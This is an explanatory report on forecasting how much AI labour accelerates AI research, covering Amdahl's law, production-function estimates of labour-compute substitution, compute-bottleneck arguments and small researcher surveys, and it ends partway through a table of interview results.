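# Forecasting how far AI labour substitutes for human AI researchers

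## How research labour relates to research progress

Until recently, people did nearly all AI research, the search for better ways to build and train AI systems. AI systems now write much of the code, and they may come to do the rest of the work. Anyone who forecasts AI therefore has to estimate early on how much faster research would go if AI did part or all of the researchers' work. This matters more than it would in most fields because faster AI research produces better AI systems, which can do more of the research.

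No one has directly measured how research progress responds to more research labour, meaning the thinking, coding and analysis that go into AI research, whether people or AI systems do them. The plausible range is wide. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates that a 900-fold rise in research labour would make progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

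### The research cycle

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), written for the research institute Epoch AI, draws on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, who described their work as a loop. A researcher picks a hypothesis, plans an experiment, writes and debugs the code, runs the experiment on a cluster of chips, and interprets the results, which suggest the next hypothesis. A loop can contain smaller ones. For example, a strange bug halfway through starts a small investigation with its own guesses and tests. Six of the eight stressed how much depends on planning, although it takes far less time than engineering and debugging. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the loop into over sixty tasks.

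A coarser split is often enough for forecasting. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, separates implementing experiments from choosing them and interpreting their results. Skill at choosing and interpreting experiments is called research taste.

Research progress depends on both labour and experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas rather than to do final training runs or serve customers. Teams in a company share a pool of chips, so while one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiment. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group's earlier timelines model counted only labour, and adding experiment compute made its forecast date for full automation of coding about a year later.

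Now suppose coding takes half of an eight-day research cycle, and AI makes coding twice as fast. Coding then takes two days instead of four, so the cycle takes six days and runs 8/6 = 1.33 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the rest of the cycle would still take four days, so the speed-up could not exceed 2. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that does not speed up limits the speed-up of the whole.

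Kokotajlo and Lifland accept the principle but not the ceiling of 2. They imagine AI that makes coding about 100 times as fast and estimate that algorithmic progress would then go 5 times as fast, because plentiful labour lets a company get more out of its compute. Today, a team that holds a fifth of the company's chips would go perhaps 1.5 times as fast if it got all of them, because the chips would idle while the team wrote code. With near-instant coding it could go almost 5 times as fast, so the company could give all its chips to its best project. AI coders could also shrink experiments, catch bugs before they ruin a run, and stop failing runs early. Kokotajlo and Lifland put a range on each effect (1.5 to 3 for reallocating chips, 1.2 to 2 for less waste, and so on), multiply them to get 5.8, and settle on 5, which they say is a guess.

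### Five quantities that people confuse

"AI makes researchers twice as fast" can mean at least five things. The table applies each meaning to the same example, in which coding takes half of every researcher's working hours, AI doubles coding speed, and nobody changes their mix of tasks.

| Quantity | What it counts | Speed-up in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on a task | How much faster a worker finishes a given task | 2 (for coding) |
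| Value of a worker's output | How much more useful work one person delivers | 1.33 |
| Effective labour of a company | How much more research work its people and AI systems get done together | 1.33 |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | How much faster the company improves what it can achieve with a fixed amount of computing power | 1.15 |
| Pace of overall capability progress | How much faster its models improve once growth in training compute counts too | 1.08 |

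The initial doubling therefore becomes a gain of eight per cent by the final step. Each step depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

When AI changes which tasks people choose to do, the time saved on their new mix of tasks can overstate the gain in value. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares time savings on the tasks a worker would have done before AI with savings on the tasks the same worker does now. In one example, an engineer splits the day between documents and code changes. A document takes an hour with or without AI, while a code change falls from five hours to one. AI makes the engineer 1.67 times as fast on the old mix of tasks and 3 times as fast on the new mix, which has many more code changes. If value depends on having both documents and code, which METR models as the square root of their product, it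 rises by a factor of 2.24.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models a worker who makes the best use of a fixed number of hours. It sets out the general ordering, in which value lies between the two time measures. The ordering can fail when people misjudge how much AI helps them or write code for fun.

Very large estimates of time saved by AI deserve some suspicion, because people use AI for some tasks they would not otherwise have done. METR calls the extreme case a "Cadillac task", which someone does only because AI has made it easy, such as building a polished dashboard for data when a plain plot would have been enough. From transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its own technical staff, METR (2026) estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used AI, and it treats those figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain. Epoch AI gives a similar warning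 about its estimates for engineers at OpenAI, who would have built less, or built something else, without AI.

A company's labour speed-up is how many times more work its researchers get done because of AI, before accounting for other limits on research. Estimating it from individual workers means adding up gains that differ between people, plus the work AI agents do on their own. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers mainly about value rather than speed, on the grounds that value is closer to a person's contribution to AI research, although it is still a proxy.

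A common simplification is that research progress rises with the square root of labour when experiment compute stays constant. Doubling labour then gives √2, or 1.41 times the progress, and doubling progress takes four times the labour. Economists would say that the output elasticity of labour is 0.5, meaning that one per cent more labour brings about half a per cent more progress. This differs from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, uses an exponent of 0.55 from the analyst Ryan Greenblatt. With that exponent, a labour speed-up of 2.83 makes research and development 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research and development takes a labour speed-up of about 3.5. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a company's staff and still disagree about whether AI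 has "doubled" its research.

The progress multiplier is the speed-up in algorithmic progress itself. The AI Futures Project has since renamed it "AI software R&D uplift". It excludes the effect of larger training runs, which account for a good part of the improvement in models. Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from compute and half from software, and so counts six years of software progress as three years of overall progress. On that assumption, a progress multiplier of 5 makes overall progress (5 + 1)/2 = 3 times as fast if training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, and 2.5 times as fast if compute stops growing.

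Applying the square root to a speed-up for the whole research cycle counts the compute bottleneck twice if the cycle includes time spent waiting for experiments to run, as some of the "everything else" in the eight-day cycle above does. The table avoids this because the half that AI leaves unchanged is human work, such as reading and planning, and compute enters only through the square root.

### Faster, more numerous or better researchers

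Research labour can grow in three ways, which differ in how much they add to research progress. Researchers can work faster (a serial gain), there can be more of them (a parallel gain), or they can be better at the job (a quality gain).

Thirty times as many researchers usually produce less progress than the original researchers working thirty times as fast. A researcher sped up thirtyfold can run thirty experiments in the time one used to take, using each result to plan the next. Thirty ordinary researchers can start thirty experiments at once, but they can't learn from one another's results before starting. They also duplicate work and spend time keeping one another informed. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and Forethought models it by raising the number of parallel workers to a power below 1. If that power were 0.5, thirty times as many people would do the work of the original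 staff sped up by √30, or about 5.5 times. If we also take the square root for compute, thirtyfold speed gives 5.5 times the progress, while thirtyfold numbers give 2.3 times.

The gains from speed are also limited, because a researcher who works thirty times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland separately estimate the gains from an AI that fully replaces the best researchers. Extrapolating from an informal poll, they estimate that working thirty times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of about 7. Having thirty times as many workers would multiply that by 3, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6, and raising everyone to the level of the best would multiply it by a further 2.5. They then reduce the total because copies of the same AI share its blind spots.

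It is unclear whether survey respondents distinguish between working faster and having more workers. METR asked them both how long the same work would have taken without AI and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire instead. METR expected higher answers to the second question, because people working in parallel are less efficient, but did not clearly find them.

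Choosing better experiments makes each research cycle more valuable without making it shorter. This is Kokotajlo and Lifland's main reply to people who invoke Amdahl's law. If an AI were very bad at implementing experiments but superb at choosing them, implementation would still take half of the researchers' time, yet progress could more than double. If the chosen experiments were N times as valuable, progress would be N times as fast. The logic seems right, but it relies heavily on research taste, where there is little evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland think research taste could improve at least a thousandfold beyond the best humans, based partly on how much researchers already differ, but they call such extrapolation highly speculative. All eight of Owen's interviewees, speaking in 2024, expected automation over the following five years to centre on coding and debugging rather than on forming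 hypotheses or analysing results.

### Assisting a researcher and replacing one

Epoch AI rates each of its research tasks from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and checks everything. At 4, AI does most of the task from a high-level request and a person supervises, and at 5 hardly anyone is involved. In the middle of the scale, where AI assists people, the number of people and the hours they can work limit total labour, however good the tools. At the top, where AI replaces them, the limit is how many copies the company can run. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario for 2027, the leading company runs 200,000 automated researchers on five per cent of its compute. Better software also reduces the compute each copy needs or makes it more capable, so labour grows as research advances, even without hiring.

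Automating one research task can make other tasks harder or take resources from them. Owen heard in interviews that someone has to inspect unreliable AI-written code, which may take as long as writing it. One interviewee argued that writing an experiment by hand is how a researcher comes to understand it well enough to debug it later. Three others pointed out that automated workers need chips, which a company might rather use for experiments. The concern about reliability is probably the most outdated, since Kwa wrote in July 2026 that people produce very little code by hand.

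### Faster than what?

A speed-up is a ratio, so it needs a baseline level of AI assistance. Suppose that the AI systems of 2024 made research 1.25 times as fast as it would be with no AI, and a later system makes it 2.5 times as fast as with no AI. Relative to 2024, the later system's speed-up is 2. A forecaster who applies the 2.5 to the pace of 2024 counts the effect of the 2024 systems twice. Published baselines differ. Forethought compares with the pace of software progress from 2020 to 2024, while Kokotajlo and Lifland ask how many weeks of work without any post-2024 AI would match one week with it.

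Because AI researchers study AI systems, Kokotajlo and Lifland's no-AI condition still allows AI as the subject of experiments. It also allows AI in fixed roles such as generating training data, but not to help choose or implement experiments. They compare with the workforce the company would have had if past hiring trends had continued. Otherwise, if a company dismissed most of its researchers once AI could do their jobs, the remaining staff would get little done without AI, and the multiplier would rise sharply although the AI had not changed.

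A multiplier also applies to only one moment. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a team working at twice the old pace uses them up sooner. The AI Futures Project found that its earlier timelines model missed this effect and implicitly treated a lasting twofold speed-up as a lasting doubling of the growth rate.

### Two kinds of expertise

Frontier researchers and forecasters might both supply these numbers, but they know different things. Frontier researchers do research or research engineering at companies training the most capable AI models, so they know how long debugging takes, how often runs fail, and what a colleague with good taste is worth. Owen argues for asking AI researchers because they are by definition the people most familiar with AI research. Forecasters have studied the question itself, which means fixing a baseline, distinguishing labour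 from progress, and checking whether answers are consistent with each other. The AI Futures Project doubts that most AI experts have thought much about forecasting, and cites a 2023 survey in which the answers changed greatly with the wording of the questions.

METR advises AI companies to question managers or productivity researchers ahead of individual contributors, because the first two groups already have to judge what the company gains from spending on AI tools.

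Even people who know the work can give inconsistent estimates of research speed-ups. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that when five current and former employees of frontier companies estimated separate speed-ups for effects such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, these typically multiplied to a good deal more than the same people's direct estimates of the overall speed-up. The forecasters' own itemised speed-ups for a fully automated researcher came to 417, which felt too high to them, and they forecast 25, relying mostly on their surveys of researchers.

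## Estimates from production functions and company data

Economists try to avoid such inconsistent guesses by looking at what AI companies buy. They use spending, headcounts and measured improvements in algorithms to estimate a production function, an equation that links research inputs to research progress. An advantage of these data is that they reflect decisions about large sums of money. But AI companies publish few of the figures required, so the results depend largely on the assumptions economists make in place of the missing data.

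### The Jones equation and the CES function

Most of this work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it for an AI company as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the company's algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. K is experiment compute and L is research labour. F combines K and L into one quantity, research effort. The constant θ fits the equation to the observed pace of progress. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work.

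The remaining symbol, φ, describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last, and if φ is above 1, it takes less effort. At φ = 0, a fixed research effort adds the same absolute amount to A every year, so the percentage growth rate halves each time A doubles.

For F, the usual choice is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

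F(K, L) = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The function is called a constant elasticity of substitution function because the elasticity, σ, stays the same however much labour or compute the company has. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. The square-root rule for labour is the Cobb-Douglas case with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1.

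Suppose AI systems raise a company's research labour 30-fold while its experiment compute stays fixed, and labour and compute have equal weights. Choose units so that labour, compute and research effort all start at 1. At σ = 0.7, ρ is −0.43, and 30 to that power is 0.233. The average of 1 (for compute) and 0.233 (for labour) is 0.616, and raising it to the power 1/ρ gives a research effort of 3.1. The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ and for a 300-fold rise in labour.

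| σ | Research effort with 30 times the labour | With 300 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 17.3 | none |
| 2.58 | 11.7 | 102 | none |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however much labour the company adds. The exponent ρ is then negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the fixed compute term. With equal weights the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 at σ = 0.5, 5 at σ = 0.7 and 512 at σ = 0.9. A modest error in σ can therefore change whether the ceiling matters.

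These are gains in research effort. If λ is below 1, the gains in algorithmic progress are smaller.

The value of σ also affects whether AI labour could keep accelerating progress with no new chips. Whitfill and Wu imagine an AI that can fully replace a human researcher, with the number of copies growing in proportion to A. If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1. If σ equals 1, the condition is stricter: φ + (1 − γ)λ must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, growth becomes explosive only if φ itself exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce explosive growth without any AI.

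### What four laboratories' spending implies about σ

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They assume that AI systems contributed no research labour in this period, so L is the number of staff.

Their method relies on changes in relative prices. Suppose a company wants a certain amount of research effort at the lowest cost, and pays a wage w for each researcher and a price r for each unit of compute. With a CES function, its cheapest mix satisfies

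ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, the company will use 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. That is 1.6 times as much at σ = 0.7 and 6 times at σ = 2.58. Whitfill and Wu therefore regress compute per employee on the price ratio, with a separate constant for each company. The slope is their estimate of σ, 2.58, which means labour and compute are strong substitutes.

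The second version replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments the company can afford, because as the best models grow, a company may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. This number is E = x × K/T, where T is the compute the company uses for training and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If results from runs a thousandth of the size carry over to the full size, x is 1,000. Using E instead of K amounts to adding training compute as a control in the regression, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10.

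Both results come from the same spending pattern, in which wages took a shrinking share of the budget. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose, as happens when two inputs are substitutes. But training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. If the input is measured in experiments instead of compute, companies were spending a growing share on the input that was becoming relatively more expensive, which suggests they could not replace it with labour.

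In this model, σ cannot be negative, because a company producing the same research effort at the lowest cost would not use less compute per researcher when compute becomes relatively cheaper. The negative estimate can only mean that σ is close to zero, where extra labour adds nothing unless experiments increase too. The estimate is also imprecise. Whitfill and Wu simulate the uncertainty in their data and get a standard error of 0.42, which implies a 95% interval from about −0.9 to 0.7.

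Neither version is clearly right. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the correct input, controlling for training compute shouldn't change the slope, but the slope changes enormously. The frontier version, however, rests on weaker data because they had no yearly figures for experiment compute. They instead took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by construction. They acknowledge that the frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed much.

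The other data have problems too. Headcounts include sales and operations staff. Company accounts give reliable wage figures for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, but most other wage figures come from job postings and salary websites. Training compute is the total used to train each company's known models, and Whitfill and Wu reuse the previous year's figure when a company has no major model in a given year.

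They tried several variations, including dropping 2024, using DeepMind alone, and using local wages to isolate price changes that the company did not cause. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, which is a little generous, because another way of calculating compute prices lowers the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, just on the complements side of 1. With equal weights, the ceiling at 0.89 is still above 300, so this difference matters less than the choice between compute and experiments.

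In the worked example, one estimate implies an 11.7-fold gain in research effort and the other implies no gain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

### Reading elasticities from cost shares

Cunningham and colleagues describe a way to estimate the current output elasticity of labour without knowing σ. If a company minimises its costs, the output elasticity of each input equals that input's share of spending.

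The argument starts from the last dollar the company spends. If a dollar of labour added more research effort than a dollar of compute, the company could save money by moving spending from compute to labour. At the cheapest mix the two must therefore add the same amount, so

w = μ × ∂F/∂L and r = μ × ∂F/∂K

where ∂F/∂L is the extra research effort from one more unit of labour, ∂F/∂K is the same for compute, and μ is the cost of one more unit of research effort. Multiplying the first equation by L and the second by K gives total spending on each input:

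wL = μ × L × ∂F/∂L and rK = μ × K × ∂F/∂K

We also assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles research effort. By Euler's theorem, L × ∂F/∂L and K × ∂F/∂K then add up to F, so total spending is μF. Labour's share of spending is therefore (L × ∂F/∂L)/F, which is the definition of its output elasticity. Assuming constant returns is harmless because λ can account for any diminishing returns to research effort as a whole.

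Whitfill, citing the news outlet The Information, reports that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Labour's share of this spending is 41 per cent, so one per cent more labour would raise research effort by about 0.41 per cent. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 1, doubling labour would raise research effort by about a third.

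Labour's share depends heavily on which spending counts as labour and which as experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume elsewhere that salary makes up only 40 per cent of a researcher's pay. If the 700 million leaves out the rest, labour cost 1,750 million and its share was 64 per cent. The ratio that Whitfill and Wu use also implies another 3,000 million for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, so much of this training spending may have gone on experiments. If experiments made up 90 per cent of the combined 4,000 million for training and experiments, and labour cost 700 million, labour's share was 16 per cent. On these figures, doubling labour could raise research effort by between 12 and 55 per cent.

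Companies may also fail to minimise costs. A company that cannot hire as many good researchers as it wants will spend less on labour than labour is worth to it, so labour's share of costs will understate the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending still reveals what the company believes an extra researcher or chip would add.

A cost share describes only the effect of small changes from the current mix, but forecasters need to know the effect of very large ones. In the worked example, labour's elasticity starts at 0.5 for every σ. After the 30-fold rise in labour, it is 0.19 if σ is 0.7, 0.5 if σ is 1, and 0.89 if σ is 2.58. Accurate company accounts would therefore establish the starting elasticity but would not resolve most of the disagreement.

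### The return to research

Another method compares how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. Cunningham and colleagues define the return to research as λ/(1 − φ), in the notation used above. This ratio accounts for both duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding improvements. A return of 1 means that, over the long run, each doubling of research effort goes with one doubling of algorithmic efficiency.

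If algorithms improve at a steady percentage rate, the return is simply the ratio of two growth rates. In the Jones equation, the growth rate of A rises by λ times the growth of research effort and falls by (1 − φ) times the growth of A itself. For growth to stay steady these must cancel, so λ × g(F) = (1 − φ) × g(A), where g means a growth rate. Rearranging gives

λ/(1 − φ) = g(A)/g(F)

Growth in research effort is the average growth of its inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. Cunningham and colleagues take staff and experiment compute as each roughly tripling every year, so the uncertain shares matter little here. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, and so get a return of ln 3/ln 3 = 1. (They go on to combine this with a staff survey.)

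The numerator is much less certain than the result suggests. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates, including 2.5-fold a year for initial training at frontier scale and tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model, which give returns of 0.8 and 2.1. The denominator may be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they do not know what share of spending it represents.

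In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar calculation using the compute needed to run models, and gets 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The earlier central estimates he collects include 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. In his simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether AI progress could keep accelerating on fixed compute, while knowing σ would remove 2 per cent. But his σ, which he sets at 0.61 with a range from 0 to 0.83, measures how easily one research task substitutes for another, and so how well AI labour on some tasks makes up for scarce human labour on the rest. His model also does not include experiment compute as a bottleneck. The 2 per cent result therefore does not show that Whitfill and Wu's question is unimportant.

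A return of 1 describes a period when labour and compute grew together. If only labour grows, research effort rises by labour's share of that growth. In a 2025 essay, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill put compute's share at about two thirds. With σ = 1, this cuts the effective return to AI labour alone to about a third of its usual value, and all of their central estimates fall below 1.

Some models take their estimate of how progress responds to labour from another field. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which simulates how AI automation would affect the economy, uses a Jones-type equation whose input is spending on software research. The exponent on spending, 0.14, is the product of two numbers. The first, 0.4, is an estimate of how progress on Stockfish, an open-source chess program, responded to human labour. Epoch AI chose this estimate because Stockfish had by far the best data. The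 second, 0.35, converts growth in spending into growth in labour.

The relevant exponent for AI labour is 0.4, because running more copies of an AI increases labour directly. Thirty times the labour would then make software progress 3.9 times as fast, compared with 1.6 times for thirty times the spending. Epoch AI says it anchors only "weakly" to the Stockfish figure. That caution seems right, because testing a change to a chess program takes far less compute than testing one on a frontier language model. *GATE* also gives the default as 0.14 in the text but 0.0625 in a table, although its calculations use 0.14.

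### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Epoch AI researchers have also used an estimate from manufacturing to argue that if software alone drove an acceleration, limited compute would halt it before efficiency had improved tenfold. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 between labour and capital in US factories.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs the argument using a CES function with equal weights. It puts the maximum speed-up at 6, slightly above the exact figure of 5 because it rounds ρ to −0.4. Economic estimates of ρ from other settings range from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to maximum speed-ups between about 2 and 100. Forethought also gives several reasons to think compute limits AI research less than machinery limits a factory.

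One problem is that the data cover too narrow a range. Economists usually estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. Nobody has tested whether σ stays constant over such a range. This weakens both Epoch AI's argument and any forecast that uses the same function with a higher σ.

Studies over longer periods also find higher values of σ. Jones has suggested that firms cannot use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but in time find production methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Forethought thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks. That seems optimistic if finding better ways to do research also requires experiments.

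Manufacturing estimates also cover only changes in the number of workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster. Whitfill and Wu's estimates leave this out too, because they treat all labour as alike. Better judgement about which experiments to run should save more compute than extra workers of the same quality would.

Forethought's most direct challenge is that a company with a fixed amount of compute may still be able to run more experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier matter, as Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes. In that version, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion, so the number of frontier experiments does not change.

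Forethought replies that global capacity for near-frontier experiments has shrunk over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought says it has not. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, unless researchers got better at learning from small runs, which would itself ease the bottleneck. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because at that value the rapid growth in the number of researchers could have partly offset the lost capacity.

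After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, Forethought also considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. It infers that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. Because this estimate of σ comes from a judgement about the maximum speed-up, using it to predict the speed-up adds no independent evidence, even if the reasoning is sound.

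Even within this narrower range, a thousandfold increase in labour, with equal weights, raises research effort about 10-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 32-fold at ρ = 0, though Forethought says the choice of ρ matters little in the early stages. Forethought tentatively gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could rise 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

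### Proposed experiments

Ho and Whitfill think little more can be learned from existing data. They also doubt that the Jones equation still applies when inputs grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough researchers could produce unlimited progress almost at once, but experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves an algorithm. This would avoid a basic problem with company data: companies choose their own mix of labour and compute, often for reasons that also affect progress. Ho and Whitfill would also test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, the number of frontier-scale experiments matters less, and Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate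 becomes more credible. Other experiments would separate gains due to better algorithms from gains due to better training data.

The large-scale test is the hardest to arrange because it needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomise both labour and experiment compute across teams, which would measure σ directly but be expensive. Using AI labour in place of human labour would make the experiment cheaper, and asking research managers what results they would expect would be cheaper still.

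## Surveys that pose hypothetical changes in labour and compute

Forecasters have asked AI researchers, mostly people they knew, to imagine a company with a tenth of its compute, or with 900 times its labour, and to guess how fast research would then go. These questions can cover changes far larger than any in a company's accounts, but nobody has worked under such conditions. The samples are also tiny, with no more than 12 people in any survey that forecasters rely on, apart from one Twitter poll.

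### Ten times the compute, or a tenth of it

In an older and larger survey, *The Main Resource is the Human*, Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023) at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, asked more than 400 AI researchers whether talent or compute was scarcer. Respondents named talent more often than compute as the main constraint. But most AI researchers don't train frontier models, and the answers don't show how much faster research would go with more of the scarcer resource.

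Kokotajlo and Lifland cite two informal polls that asked people how much faster their research would go with ten times their current compute. Of the 185 people who answered the Twitter poll, 25.6 per cent expected to go less than 20 per cent faster and 36.8 per cent expected to go more than twice as fast. Most of the rest chose the option in between, so the median is between 1.2 and 2 times the current speed, probably towards the upper end.

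The other poll went to AI safety researchers on Slack. Six estimated how fast they would work with ten times the compute. Their answers ranged from barely any gain to more than 1.5 times their current speed, with a median of 1.18. The poll also asked how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. One person said 0.2 of their current speed, one said a little under 0.5, and two gave ranges, 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.75 to 0.9. A fifth said 1 for theoretical research and 0.5 for empirical research. Kokotajlo and Lifland count the fifth person's two answers separately and get a median of 0.6.

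These answers can also be used to estimate the effect of faster labour, because researchers who work faster with the same total compute have less of it for each hour of work. If a tenth of the compute cuts hourly progress to 0.6 of its usual rate, someone working ten times as fast makes 10 × 0.6 = 6 times the usual progress per calendar day.

At the median, these researchers would lose 40 per cent of their speed with a tenth of their compute, but gain only 18 per cent with ten times as much. If the output elasticity of compute were constant, a 40 per cent loss would imply a 67 per cent gain. The smaller gain is consistent with compute and labour being complements, since extra chips do little for someone who cannot write experiments fast enough to use them. If progress is proportional to research effort, the CES function fits both medians when σ is 0.63. Unlimited labour could then make research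 at most 38 times as fast.

That ceiling changes more than thirtyfold depending on which answer we keep from the fifth person, a safety researcher who answered separately for empirical research and theory. If we keep only the empirical answer, the median falls to 0.5, σ to 0.56 and the ceiling to 12. If we keep only the theory answer, the median rises to 0.7, σ to 0.73 and the ceiling to about 400.

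The respondents were also thinking about their own work rather than a whole company's, and safety research often needs little compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that frontier researchers would lose more, and they lower the 0.6 to 0.4 before using it.

### The best researchers and the median ones

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who worked, or had worked, as researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best people than if everyone were as good as its median person. The median of the eight answers was a factor of 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before seeing the answers. When the question covered only differences in experiment selection, the median was 3.25.

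If the effects multiply, engineering and everything else account for the remaining factor of 1.9. These researchers therefore think choosing experiments well matters more than carrying them out well.

Under the square-root rule for labour, a company of median researchers would need 39 times as many researchers to go 6.25 times as fast. A forecast based on the quality of AI researchers can therefore be much higher than one based on their number.

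The 6.25 may be too high. People judge their best colleagues by results, and the best researchers at a company probably also get more chips, better collaborators and first choice of projects. Researchers could not all have those advantages if everyone were that good, so respondents who attributed the effects of these advantages to talent would have given too high a number.

The AI Futures Project later surveyed 12 people about research taste. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the project's December 2025 model, which measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment they select. The model sets the gap in taste between the top and median researchers at about 3.7. This gap is one of the inputs that determine whether better taste alone could keep accelerating AI progress.

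The model also assumes that each standard deviation of ability multiplies taste by the same factor. Respondents' answers about researchers at the median, the 90th percentile and the top can be used to check this. If the assumption holds, taste should grow as steeply from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. The median ratio of the two slopes was 1.01 if respondents were picturing 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if they were picturing 100. Both are close to 1, so the answers show no sign of taste levelling off among the best researchers. If the 3.7-fold difference between the median and the top is spread evenly over about three standard deviations, a researcher at the 90th percentile has about 1.75 times the median researcher's taste.

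By the same rule, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median has 50 times the median taste. The survey can't support that number, because nobody has ever met such a researcher.

### Thirty copies of everyone, working thirty times as fast

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports the most detailed evidence, which comes from interviews in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers found these participants through their professional networks. Forethought thinks the participants best represent researchers who expect fairly quick AI progress.

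The interviewers asked each researcher to imagine that 30 AI copies of each employee had taken over the company's work. Each copy had the skills of the person it replaced and worked 30 times as fast, so research labour rose 900-fold. The copies ran on their own chips, and compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate.

Researchers first picked a project they had worked on that lasted at least a month, and estimated how long it would have taken in this scenario. They then estimated how long the whole field would need to make the progress it would otherwise make in 3, 10 and 30 years. Finally, the interviewers listed possible ways around the compute bottleneck and asked how much each would help. The table shows the answers as multiples of normal speed.

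| Researcher | Own past project | Overall AI progress | No bugs | Better experiment design | Smaller experiments | Better allocation of staff and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 (3 years' progress), 2–2.5 (10 years'), 3 (30 years') | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 (5 years') | 1.5–2 | less than for bugs | more than for bugs | about the same as for bugs |
| 3 | 8–11, possibly far more | 20 (60 years') | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 | 10–100 |
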